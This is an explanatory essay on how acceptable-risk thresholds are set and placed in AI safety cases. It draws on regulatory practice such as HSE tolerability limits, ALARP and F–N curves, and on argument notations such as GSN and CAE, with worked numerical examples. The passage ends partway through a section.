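# Acceptable-risk thresholds in AI safety cases and their separation from factual evidence

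## What a safety case claims and where the threshold enters

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations, and some AI developers, governments and academics now want them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Whether a system is "safe enough" depends on a threshold. Researchers can measure how often a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but they cannot determine by measurement how often is too often. Some person or institution has to decide how much harm, at what probability, is acceptable.

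The definition above follows *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in those sectors once assured safety by following set design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to assess their systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. A developer who writes one has to argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and listing the tests it ran or the standards it followed is not enough. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence for this and that critics blame them for a false sense of assurance.

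Other definitions word the threshold differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to be "acceptably safe" for its context. *Safety Cases* (2024) avoids the word "acceptable" by using "unlikely to cause significant harm", but someone must still decide how unlikely the harm must be and what counts as significant. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which follows UK defence policy, defines a system as acceptably safe when it meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible duty holders to sign them off. Whether they signed is a matter of record, but their grounds for signing typically include a demonstration that the risk is tolerable, and the definition leaves that judgement to them.

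### The parts of a case and the people who handle them

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

- The scope describes the system, its deployment and the assumptions under which the argument holds.
- The objectives are the requirements a system must meet to count as safe enough.
- The arguments are the chain of claims leading from the evidence to the objectives.
- The evidence consists of observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of company procedures.

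The sketch fills in each part of a safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant watches for misuse and flags it to staff. The sketch makes an inability argument, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. It lists a set of dangerous capabilities, each with a red line, and claims that the model crosses none of them. The evidence includes a consultation with experts on where the red lines belong, evaluation results, reports from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its failures) and a forecast of how much later improvements might increase the model's abilities.

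The most important part of the sketch here is its objective, which defines risk as unacceptable when the annual probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or higher. This is a good worked example because it is short and exact, but it is not a proposed standard. Buhl and colleagues offer the whole sketch as an illustration and expressly do not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

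The objective requires the developer to show that the yearly probability is strictly below 10⁻⁷. This limit applies to one system in one deployment, so ten systems, each just under it, could together carry a yearly probability close to one in a million. The same limit covers every event with 1,000 or more deaths. At a probability of 10⁻⁷, an event with 1,000 deaths contributes 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while an event with a billion deaths contributes 100. An event with 900 deaths falls outside the objective. These features don't make the objective a bad one, but they show how many decisions go into writing a single line of it.

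The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system goes ahead. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Where there is regulation, the regulator typically sets the objectives. Where developers choose their own objectives, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess that choice along with the rest of the case.

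### Risk, criteria and thresholds

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, although in everyday speech the word often means likelihood alone. In an example from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a company decides to deploy its system even though this raises the risk of someone malicious using it to acquire a biological weapon by 0.01%. In a safety case, a developer normally has to defend the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

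"Combination" doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. The usual method is to multiply them, but this fails when the severity is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, in which case even a negligible probability of one would dominate the assessment. Taken literally, any finite limit on the product would then rule out every system with a nonzero chance of causing such a catastrophe.

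An acceptance criterion is any condition under which a risk counts as acceptable. It need not contain a number. For example, one criterion Koessler and colleagues mention is that the people affected have consented.

A risk threshold is an acceptance criterion that sets a limit on risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity. The 10⁻⁷ objective is an example.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer requires extra safeguards or stops. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from a developer's policy, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Such thresholds are proxies for risk. Koessler and colleagues note that harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.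 Capability thresholds are still the most common form of acceptance criterion for frontier AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

A developer who uses capability thresholds still seems to be deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance. It gives one developer only 10% for defining its tolerance in words, partly because terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave so much to the company's discretion. Similarly, in a safety case, a model below the red line is safe enough only if models below that line pose an acceptable risk, so Buhl and colleagues require the developer to justify where the red lines are.

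### Two claims in one sentence

"The system is acceptably safe" contains two claims of different kinds:

- **Factual claim:** in this setting, the risk from the system is at most R.
- **Value claim:** in this setting, a risk of R or anything lower is acceptable.

The conclusion requires both. Suppose evaluators knew for certain that a model had a one in twenty million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 deaths. Someone who would accept no more than one in a billion could agree with every measurement and still refuse to deploy the model, without contradicting herself. Suppose instead that a legislature had decided that anything below 10⁻⁷ is acceptable. The public would still not know whether this model met that threshold, because its actual risk might be one in a thousand.

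To conclude that a system is safe enough, a developer must claim that risks below a certain line are acceptable, not just that risks above it are unacceptable. Regulators in several industries set a line above which every risk is unacceptable, but still require operators to reduce risks in a middle band below it as far as is reasonably practicable. Buhl and colleagues' objective includes the claim a developer needs only because they word it as a definition of unacceptable risk, which implies that any risk outside the definition is acceptable.

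This division is much older than AI safety cases. ISO/IEC distinguish risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial about William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk*, Davis (1976) wrote that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that it is up to the public or its representatives to decide whether the risk is acceptable and the product therefore safe.

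The ISO/IEC definition of tolerable risk complicates the separation between thresholds and factual evidence. It defines tolerable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and a survey could discover what a society accepts. But the value claim in a safety case is usually about whether society ought to accept that level, which a survey can't establish.

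The factual side of a safety case also involves values. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, concludes that risk is both fact-laden and value-laden, rejecting the views that physical facts alone determine it and that it is a social construction independent of those facts. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, goes further toward the social view and calls risk a social construct, influenced by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as how people will use a system.

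The 10⁻⁷ example partly supports them, since somebody chose to count deaths but not injuries, and somebody chose the figure of 1,000. But once people have fixed those terms, whether the yearly probability is below 10⁻⁷ depends on how the system and the world behave, not on what anyone wants. The first claim is "factual" in this limited sense, which is enough to distinguish it from the claim that R is acceptable.

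### Three kinds of separation

People who want to keep thresholds apart from evidence can mean quite different things by it.

**Separation on the page** means putting the threshold and the evidence in different, labelled parts of the case, as the layout in Buhl and colleagues does. This takes little effort and is useful because a reader who thinks 10⁻⁷ is too lax can substitute a stricter number and check whether the same evidence is still enough to meet it.

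**Separation of responsibility** means that different people set the threshold and assess the evidence. *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers* gives two reasons citizens might want this. They want risk management to serve society's goals, so they have a reason to elect risk managers. They also want factual assessments kept free of political views, which is a reason not to elect the assessors. The paper reports a long-standing complaint that assessors make value judgements anyway, which people with a stake in the outcome cannot influence, and raises the question of whether the two jobs can be separated even in principle.

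**Separation in reasoning** means that someone can judge the evidence sufficient without making any judgement about what is at stake. This is the most demanding of the three kinds of separation. The dispute is about the core scientific work of analysing, synthesising and interpreting evidence. MacGillivray (2019) confines his inquiry to that work because he takes it as obvious that the choice of decision criteria is value-laden.

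A lower threshold needs more evidence because "below 10⁻⁷" is a logically stronger claim than "below 10⁻³", regardless of anyone's values, so this alone is not a breach of this last kind. But if the confidence the assessor needs, say 90% or 99.9%, depends on how bad a mistake would be, then a value judgement has entered the factual half of the case. Philosophers discuss this under the name of inductive risk, which is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, together with the consequences of that error.

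A safety case can have any of these separations without the others. A developer regulating itself can write its chosen limit in a box marked "objectives" and then run all the evaluations in-house. The document then separates the limit from the evidence, but the developer is responsible for both. If a regulator sets the limit instead, responsibility is divided, but the developer's document may still mix the limit, assumptions and test results in one long narrative.

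Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10⁻⁷, an independent laboratory assesses the evidence, and every part of the case is properly labelled. The laboratory must still decide how many failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability are enough to conclude that the model lacks it. If it asks for more attempts because thousands of people could die, the stakes are influencing how it assesses the evidence, however well the two institutions have divided the work. Conversely, one analyst who both sets the limit and weighs the evidence might keep the stakes out of her assessment by using the same standard of proof she would use for a trivial harm.

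### Four views

There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is that public authorities should set the threshold, because they have the best claim to decide what risks society must bear, and that developers should then show that their systems meet it. The second is that value judgements shape the evidence as well as the threshold, since nobody can call evidence sufficient without weighing the consequences of being wrong. The third, which is close to Habli's, is that the developer should defend the threshold in the safety case itself, by arguing openly that the remaining risk is acceptable and fairly distributed. The people affected should take part in that argument. The fourth, held by those who distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, is that developers should rely on capability thresholds and judgement instead of stated risk levels.

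## How acceptable-risk thresholds are chosen

Safety regulators were writing acceptance criteria long before frontier AI existed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in the UK, has published the reasoning behind its own. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts regulators' criteria into three types, according to the principle behind them:

- On an equity-based criterion, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. In practice this often becomes a fixed limit that no individual's risk may exceed, whatever the benefits.
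- On a utility-based criterion, the regulator compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, and may deliberately tilt the balance towards safety.
- On a technology-based criterion, an operator has done enough when it uses state-of-the-art controls.

HSE thinks none of these approaches works everywhere. Fixed limits often lead assessors to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk a person may face. A rule requiring state-of-the-art controls would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE's framework therefore combines the three, with a fixed limit at the top, cost-weighing below it and good practice throughout. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, report that industry widely uses HSE's document to decide where the boundaries lie. As of June 2025, HSE did not intend to change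 its principles.

### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is the easiest criterion to apply, since the operator only has to estimate the risk and compare it with a number. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶.

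The aviation limit is a hundred times smaller than the 10⁻⁷ in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, but it is a probability per hour rather than per year. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year exactly at the limit would have a yearly failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 30 times higher than 10⁻⁷.

Aviation also expresses the standard in words. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes it as a failure "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would log 75 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the expected number of failures would be 0.075, so the numerical and verbal standards agree for a fleet of that size. With 20,000 aircraft, the expected number would be 1.5, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ would no longer meet the verbal standard. A limit per unit of use therefore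 depends on an assumption about total use.

The UK nuclear limits come from a document that HSE wrote after a public inquiry. HSE published it even though many experts at the time thought risk estimates were too uncertain or too hard for people to grasp, because it believed the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks. It set the upper limit at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. It set the lower limit at one in a million a year for both groups. HSE justified the lower limit by arguing that people already live with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and accept risks of around one in a million to use gas and electricity.

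HSE points out that the upper limits rarely make a difference. Even in dangerous industries, workers' actual risk in 1999/2000 was far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, at about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (not counting sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE had derived the limits for the activities hardest to control. Most of the pressure on an ordinary operator comes from the duty that applies below the upper limit.

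### As low as reasonably practicable

Below the upper line, operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. Operators must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only after showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under another judgment that HSE quotes, cost should have less weight when the risk is greater.

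Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people, and a new barrier would remove that chance for the plant's remaining 20 years. The barrier would prevent 0.005 expected deaths a year, or 0.1 in total. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of new roads. At that value the barrier is worth about £100,000, ignoring injuries, property damage and discounting. If it cost £150,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would still have to install it unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which would be hard. If the barrier cost £10 million, the operator could probably refuse to install it. The court's definition does not specify how many times the benefit the cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate.

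The calculation depends on several value judgements besides that multiple. HSE considers more than £1 million appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, quotes guidance that judgements of gross disproportion should take into account whether many people could be killed at once. However, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions where this societal risk was the only concern.

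HSE usually starts from recognised good practice rather than a calculation like this. It expects operators to adopt that practice whatever their risk estimates are, and in its experience this controls most risks effectively. It acknowledges that good practice may not exist for new or little-studied hazards, in which case it has to look for other options. Frontier AI is new and changing quickly, so a developer making an ALARP argument would have fewer settled practices to cite than a chemical company would. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for harmful risk aversion and stifling innovation, while its defenders value the continuing pressure to reduce risk.

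ALARP also changes what a safety case has to prove. With a fixed limit, the value claim is that any risk of R or lower is acceptable. Under ALARP, two systems could carry the same risk and only one be acceptable, because the other's developer had turned down a cheap safeguard. Below the lower line of one in a million, HSE would not usually demand more, but it still expects operators to take any further measures that are reasonably practicable.

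### Comparison and marginal risk

Another approach requires a new system to be no more dangerous than an existing one that does the same job. US nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal. The advantage is that nobody needs to say how many deaths are acceptable in the abstract. But the approach assumes that the existing system's risk is acceptable, and that people will judge the new one by the same standard.

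Bloomfield and Rushby report that being killed by an autonomous vehicle "has been judged to be 100 times less" tolerable than being killed in an accident that a human driver started. If that is right, a self-driving car exactly as safe as a human driver would miss that standard by a factor of 100. "No worse than a human" and "100 times better than a human" are both comparative criteria, and crash statistics don't determine which one a regulator should adopt.

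Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. A danger that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control, has no earlier level to subtract. Koessler and colleagues also want the increase stated in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a power grid from 2% to 2.1%. The relative increase is 5% and the absolute increase is one in a thousand. If the chance had started at 0.002%, the same relative increase would add only one in a million.

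The harder problem is choosing the baseline for marginal risk, which could be a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world with today's models except the developer's own. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models one after another. The first gives attackers a new tool, but the other nine add almost nothing because attackers already have what they need, so those nine could pass a strict marginal test. If the baseline also includes models that rivals are expected to release, even the first company could claim that its model adds little. Koessler and colleagues warn that this could lead each company to act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

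### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and colleagues find three main ways of setting an acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people already run, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

The classic attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its activities, and he used historical data to estimate that balance. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimates of what people gained from each activity, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit, and that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

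Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues objected in *Acceptable Risk* that people who put up with a risk do not necessarily find it acceptable. They may not know how large it is, or may have no affordable alternative. Starr's method also assumes that past arrangements were good and that people's values won't change. And society-wide totals hide cases where one group gets the benefits and another bears the risks. These objections seem right to the extent that the aim is to find out what people ought to have to accept. Past behaviour is still evidence of what people care about, and Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk resembles HSE's practice of setting a stricter limit for the public than for workers.

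Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from others. Koessler and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many use the same limit of one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. Copying is easy and gives some consistency, but a copied limit still reflects the judgement that whoever first set it made about benefits and costs in their own industry. Regulators agree much less on limits for accidents that could kill many people at once. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ across industries and countries, a factor of 100,000.

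Few regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but maritime regulators have. They calculated the benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need some kind of cost-benefit analysis because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure of those benefits, though, because a scientific advance that a model made possible might never appear in its developer's accounts.

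### The choices inside a number

Setting a limit on acceptable risk requires deciding which risks count. A limit on deaths leaves out injuries, economic damage and discrimination. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's yearly planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The limit may also have to cover the whole world, since companies offer their models globally. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, consider individuals within a mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles.

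A threshold also depends on whether it covers each risk separately or all of them together. The US aerospace industry once had a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for debris, toxic gases and blast from a rocket launch. It replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined, which allows about the same total risk. A developer who copied the 10⁻⁴ limit and applied it separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would allow three times that total.

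A threshold can limit individual risk, the chance that any given person dies, or societal risk, the chance that an event kills many people. An individual limit is close to useless for worldwide catastrophes. If a system had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's yearly risk of death from it would be one in a million, which is right at the limit of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. Only a societal limit would treat this as worse than an equal chance of killing one person.

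Regulators also care about which people are at risk. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. In Britain in the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of being killed by gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below HSE's lower line. HSE still took firm enforcement action where appropriate, because negligent landlords were endangering tenants, often young people, to avoid the cost of simple checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government licensed commercial providers of certain adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low. In both cases, the average risk did not reflect what troubled people.

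Koessler and colleagues identify three normative trade-offs in choosing the level once the scope is fixed. The most basic is how to weigh harms against benefits. Greater benefits justify a higher limit, but somebody has to decide how much scientific progress would compensate for, say, more discrimination or disinformation. They argue that benefits should always count in setting a limit, even if no one may then cite them to justify exceeding it.

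Regulators also have to decide how much the cost of reducing risk should count. They can raise the limit where safety is expensive, or keep an absolute limit and consider cost only below it, as with ALARP. HSE's advice on housing shows how much difference cost can make. HSE advises against most significant new housing near a chemical plant where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than its 1 in 10,000 limit for the public. It explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses is relatively cheap, whereas making an existing site safer can be expensive.

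The last question is how to handle uncertainty about the limit and the risk estimate. A limit that is too strict or an estimate that is too high can block a system worth having, while the opposite errors can let a dangerous one through. Anyone who worries more about dangerous systems can set a lower limit to leave a safety margin, and Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger when the harm is serious and irreversible. HSE builds some of its caution into the estimate instead. When assessors are very unsure how likely an accident is, they assume it will happen and consider only the consequences. For many workplace chemicals, nobody can calculate a probability of harm, so the regulator limits exposure, much as AI developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk.

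Safety margins multiply when they are added to both the risk estimate and the limit. If assessors overstate the risk by a factor of ten to be safe, and the regulator has already made the limit ten times stricter for the same reason, the system has to be 100 times safer than the original limit required, although each meant to add only a factor of ten. Someone who reads only the final comparison of the estimate with the limit could not tell that this had happened.

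### A worked example with 1,000 deaths

Regulators often use a frequency-number curve, or F–N curve, to limit large accidents. The curve shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, for each value of N. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and the estimated curve has to stay below it.

HSE proposes one point for such a limit, where the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year (2 × 10⁻⁴). It based this criterion on a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements to the site and discussion in Parliament. HSE applies the criterion to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls in one place. It warns that the criterion may not be valid for very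 different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

AI is at least as different from a chemical works as a stadium is, so what follows is an illustration and not HSE policy. To extend the limit from 50 deaths to N deaths, one can use

F(N) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ × (50 / N)ᵃ

where the exponent a expresses how averse the regulator is to large accidents. With a = 1, the permitted frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that kills 1,000 people is 20 times larger than one that kills 50, so it must be 20 times rarer, and the limit is 10⁻⁵ a year. With a = 2, the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. The accident must then be 400 times rarer, and the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

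When a = 1, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts the same as 20 accidents with 50 deaths each. When a = 2, it counts the same as 400 of them. One reason to want this extra aversion is that a very large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community's ability to recover, while 20 smaller accidents spread over many years would not. But someone who thinks every death matters equally could reply that the steeper curve leads to spending money on preventing rare disasters when that money would have saved more lives elsewhere. Dutch nuclear regulators use a = 2. Their limit is 10⁻⁵/N² for accidents with 10 × N deaths, which gives 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 deaths.

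Buhl and colleagues' figure of 10⁻⁷ is stricter than both extensions of HSE's limit, by a factor of 100 when a = 1 and a factor of 5 when a = 2. These factors overstate how much stricter the AI figure is. A chemical plant just below HSE's limit is barely tolerable, and its operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas a system just below 10⁻⁷ in the illustrative safety case has met its objective.

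The 10⁻⁷ threshold also applies to each model separately. Suppose 50 models are in use, each with a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If their failures are independent, the probability of at least one such event in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)⁵⁰, or almost exactly 5 × 10⁻⁶ (one in 200,000). The table compares this total with several limits, treating all 50 models as if they were one activity. The UK transport and Swiss limits are from the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

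| Upper limit for an event with 1,000 deaths | Yearly limit | Total from 50 models (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 10⁻⁴ | one-twentieth of the limit |
| HSE's limit extended with a = 1 (illustration) | 10⁻⁵ | half the limit |
| HSE's limit extended with a = 2 (illustration) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 times the limit |
| Dutch nuclear formula | 10⁻⁹ | 5,000 times the limit |
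| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 10⁻⁹ | 5,000 times the limit |

Whether the 50 models together are acceptable therefore depends on the exponent, and a regulator cannot determine which exponent to use from facts about the models. The first row gives another reason not to read the extensions as policy, since the UK's actual limit for transporting dangerous substances is ten times laxer than even the more lenient extension.

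The models might not fail independently. Developers use similar methods and data, so one flaw could affect many models at once. In the extreme case, all 50 fail together or none do. The probability of a joint failure is 10⁻⁷ a year, and it would kill 50,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the same as before, 0.005 a year. With a = 1, the limit for 50,000 deaths is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability is still half the limit. With a = 2, the limit is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the probability exceeds it by a factor of 500 instead of 10.

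A limit normally covers one source of risk at a time. Fifty chemical sites, each at HSE's line, would together have about a 1 in 100 chance every year of an accident killing at least 50 people. A regulator who wanted to limit the total risk from AI would have to divide that limit among models. With equal shares, a total limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would allow each of 50 independent models 10⁻⁸, and a total limit of 10⁻⁷ would allow each 2 × 10⁻⁹. The regulator would also need to decide whether equal shares are fair when one model has a thousand times as many users as another, and how to change the shares when a company releases a 51st model.

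## How goal-based arguments place the threshold

Once someone has chosen a limit such as 10⁻⁷, the author of a safety case still has to decide where it goes in the argument, which affects what a reviewer can object to. In a goal-based argument, the author starts from the claim they want to establish, such as "this model is acceptably safe to deploy", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Authors often draw the argument as a diagram, because readers of a long narrative can struggle to tell which sentences are claims and which claims support which.

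### Goal Structuring Notation

Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most common notation for these diagrams. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation, sets out GSN's rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The table applies GSN's six main elements to a model like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

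| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The model is acceptably safe to deploy |
| Strategy | A way of breaking a goal into smaller goals | Consider each dangerous capability in turn |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of the cyberattack evaluation |
| Context | Definitions and background | Anyone with a free account can use the model |
| Assumption | A claim that the argument relies on but does not support | The list of dangerous capabilities is complete |
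| Justification | A reason for a choice the author made | A standard calls for testing each capability separately |

Two kinds of link connect the elements. A "supported by" link runs from a goal to a strategy, from a strategy to smaller goals, and eventually from a goal to a solution. An "in context of" link attaches a context, assumption or justification to a goal or strategy. Only "supported by" links lead down to evidence, so the author has to argue for a threshold written as a goal but not for one written as context.

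Hawkins recommends building the diagram with a six-step method by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher. An author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, sets out the basis for the strategy, and writes the smaller claims that follow from it. The author repeats these five steps until evidence can support every claim, then cites that evidence in the sixth step. An author who follows this method will normally define "acceptably safe" at the second step, before citing any test results.

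The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Lee and colleagues describe a claim as a true-or-false statement, an argument as the rule that connects a claim to its support, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. CAE has no element for context or justification, so an author has to write the threshold into a claim or into the reasoning between claims.

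Bloomfield and Rushby use a stricter version of CAE, in which they generally expect every step to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. "The yearly probability is below 10⁻⁷" does not guarantee "the model is acceptably safe", so the author has to add a side-claim, which states the condition that makes the step valid. Here the side-claim would be that any probability below 10⁻⁷ is acceptable. Under this rule the author must state the value claim, which a GSN author can leave unstated because most GSN arguments only aim to make the conclusion probable.

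### Three places for 10⁻⁷

The simplest option in GSN is to attach the threshold to the top goal as context. The goal reads "The model is acceptably safe to deploy", and a box beside it reads "Acceptably safe means a yearly probability below 10⁻⁷ of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths". The argument below the goal then only has to show that the probability is below 10⁻⁷. With this definition, the top goal is a factual claim worded as a value claim.

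A reviewer can ask whether the definition is clear, whether it fits the deployment, and whether the author copied the number correctly from its source. She can also object that 10⁻⁷ is too lax. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that anyone who attaches a context is asserting that it is appropriate, and a reviewer can dispute that assertion like any other. But the author has given no reasons for 10⁻⁷, so the reviewer would have to start the debate without an argument to respond to.

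Reviewers may not think to start it. Hawkins works through a safety case for an insulin pump in which a context box defines "adequately safe" as meeting the ALARP test for every hazard, as the relevant guidance requires. He then plays the part of a critic and raises five challenges:

- The design document may not match the pump as manufactured.
- The user might modify the pump.
- The user might not follow the instructions.
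- The list of hazards might be incomplete.
- The list leaves out allergic reactions, which earlier pumps are known to have caused.

These are all good challenges, but none is about the definition of "adequately safe". Hawkins's method allows challenges to any element and the example is deliberately simple, so this is only weak evidence about what reviewers do in practice. Still, reviewers could plausibly fail to scrutinize a definition that has official backing.

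A second option is to keep the threshold as context and add a justification next to it. Suppose the justification reads "10⁻⁷ is ten times stricter than the one in a million a year that many regulators use". A reviewer could reply that the comparison is meaningless, because those regulators apply one in a million to a single person's risk of death, whereas 10⁻⁷ here is the probability of killing at least 1,000 people. She couldn't have made this objection to the context alone. But if the justification is "our board considers 10⁻⁷ prudent", she can only agree or disagree. SCSC's formal model of GSN classes an assumption as an "assumed" claim and a justification as an "axiomatic" one, and authors normally support neither with further argument.

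The third option is to make the threshold a goal with its own supporting argument. The top goal, "The model is acceptably safe to deploy", then rests on two smaller goals:

- **G1:** The yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 10⁻⁷.
- **G2:** Any yearly probability below 10⁻⁷ of such an event is acceptable for this model in this setting.

G1 is the factual claim from the beginning and G2 is the value claim, each in its own box. Under G2, the author might argue that the body that chose 10⁻⁷ had the authority to do so, that the model's benefits are worth the risk, and that the total risk from all similar models is also acceptable. A reviewer can dispute any of these. She might accept that the benefits are large but point out that 50 such models would together have a yearly probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶. She can also accept everything under G1 and still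 reject the top goal, and anyone reading her review would see where she disagreed.

GSN arguments are supposed to end in evidence, though, and evidence alone can't establish G2. If a survey found that 80% of people accepted the risk, the author would still need a premise such as that a risk is acceptable when a large majority would accept it. That premise will probably appear at the bottom of the diagram as an assumption or a justification. Making the threshold a goal therefore replaces a bare number with a more general principle, which is still an undefended value judgement but may be easier for readers to assess.

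The best option depends on who chose the threshold. If a regulator set 10⁻⁷ by law, the developer has little reason to defend it, and a context box with a one-line justification is probably enough. If the developer chose the threshold, it can't appeal to anyone else's authority, so it should make the threshold a goal. Some people want the developer to go further and give a full ethical argument for it.

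### Changing 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵

One way to test whether a safety case keeps its threshold separate from its evidence is to change the threshold and see what else has to change. Suppose the acceptable probability of the model causing a disaster rises 100-fold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. If the threshold and the evidence were completely separate, the author would only have to edit the threshold and the reasons for it.

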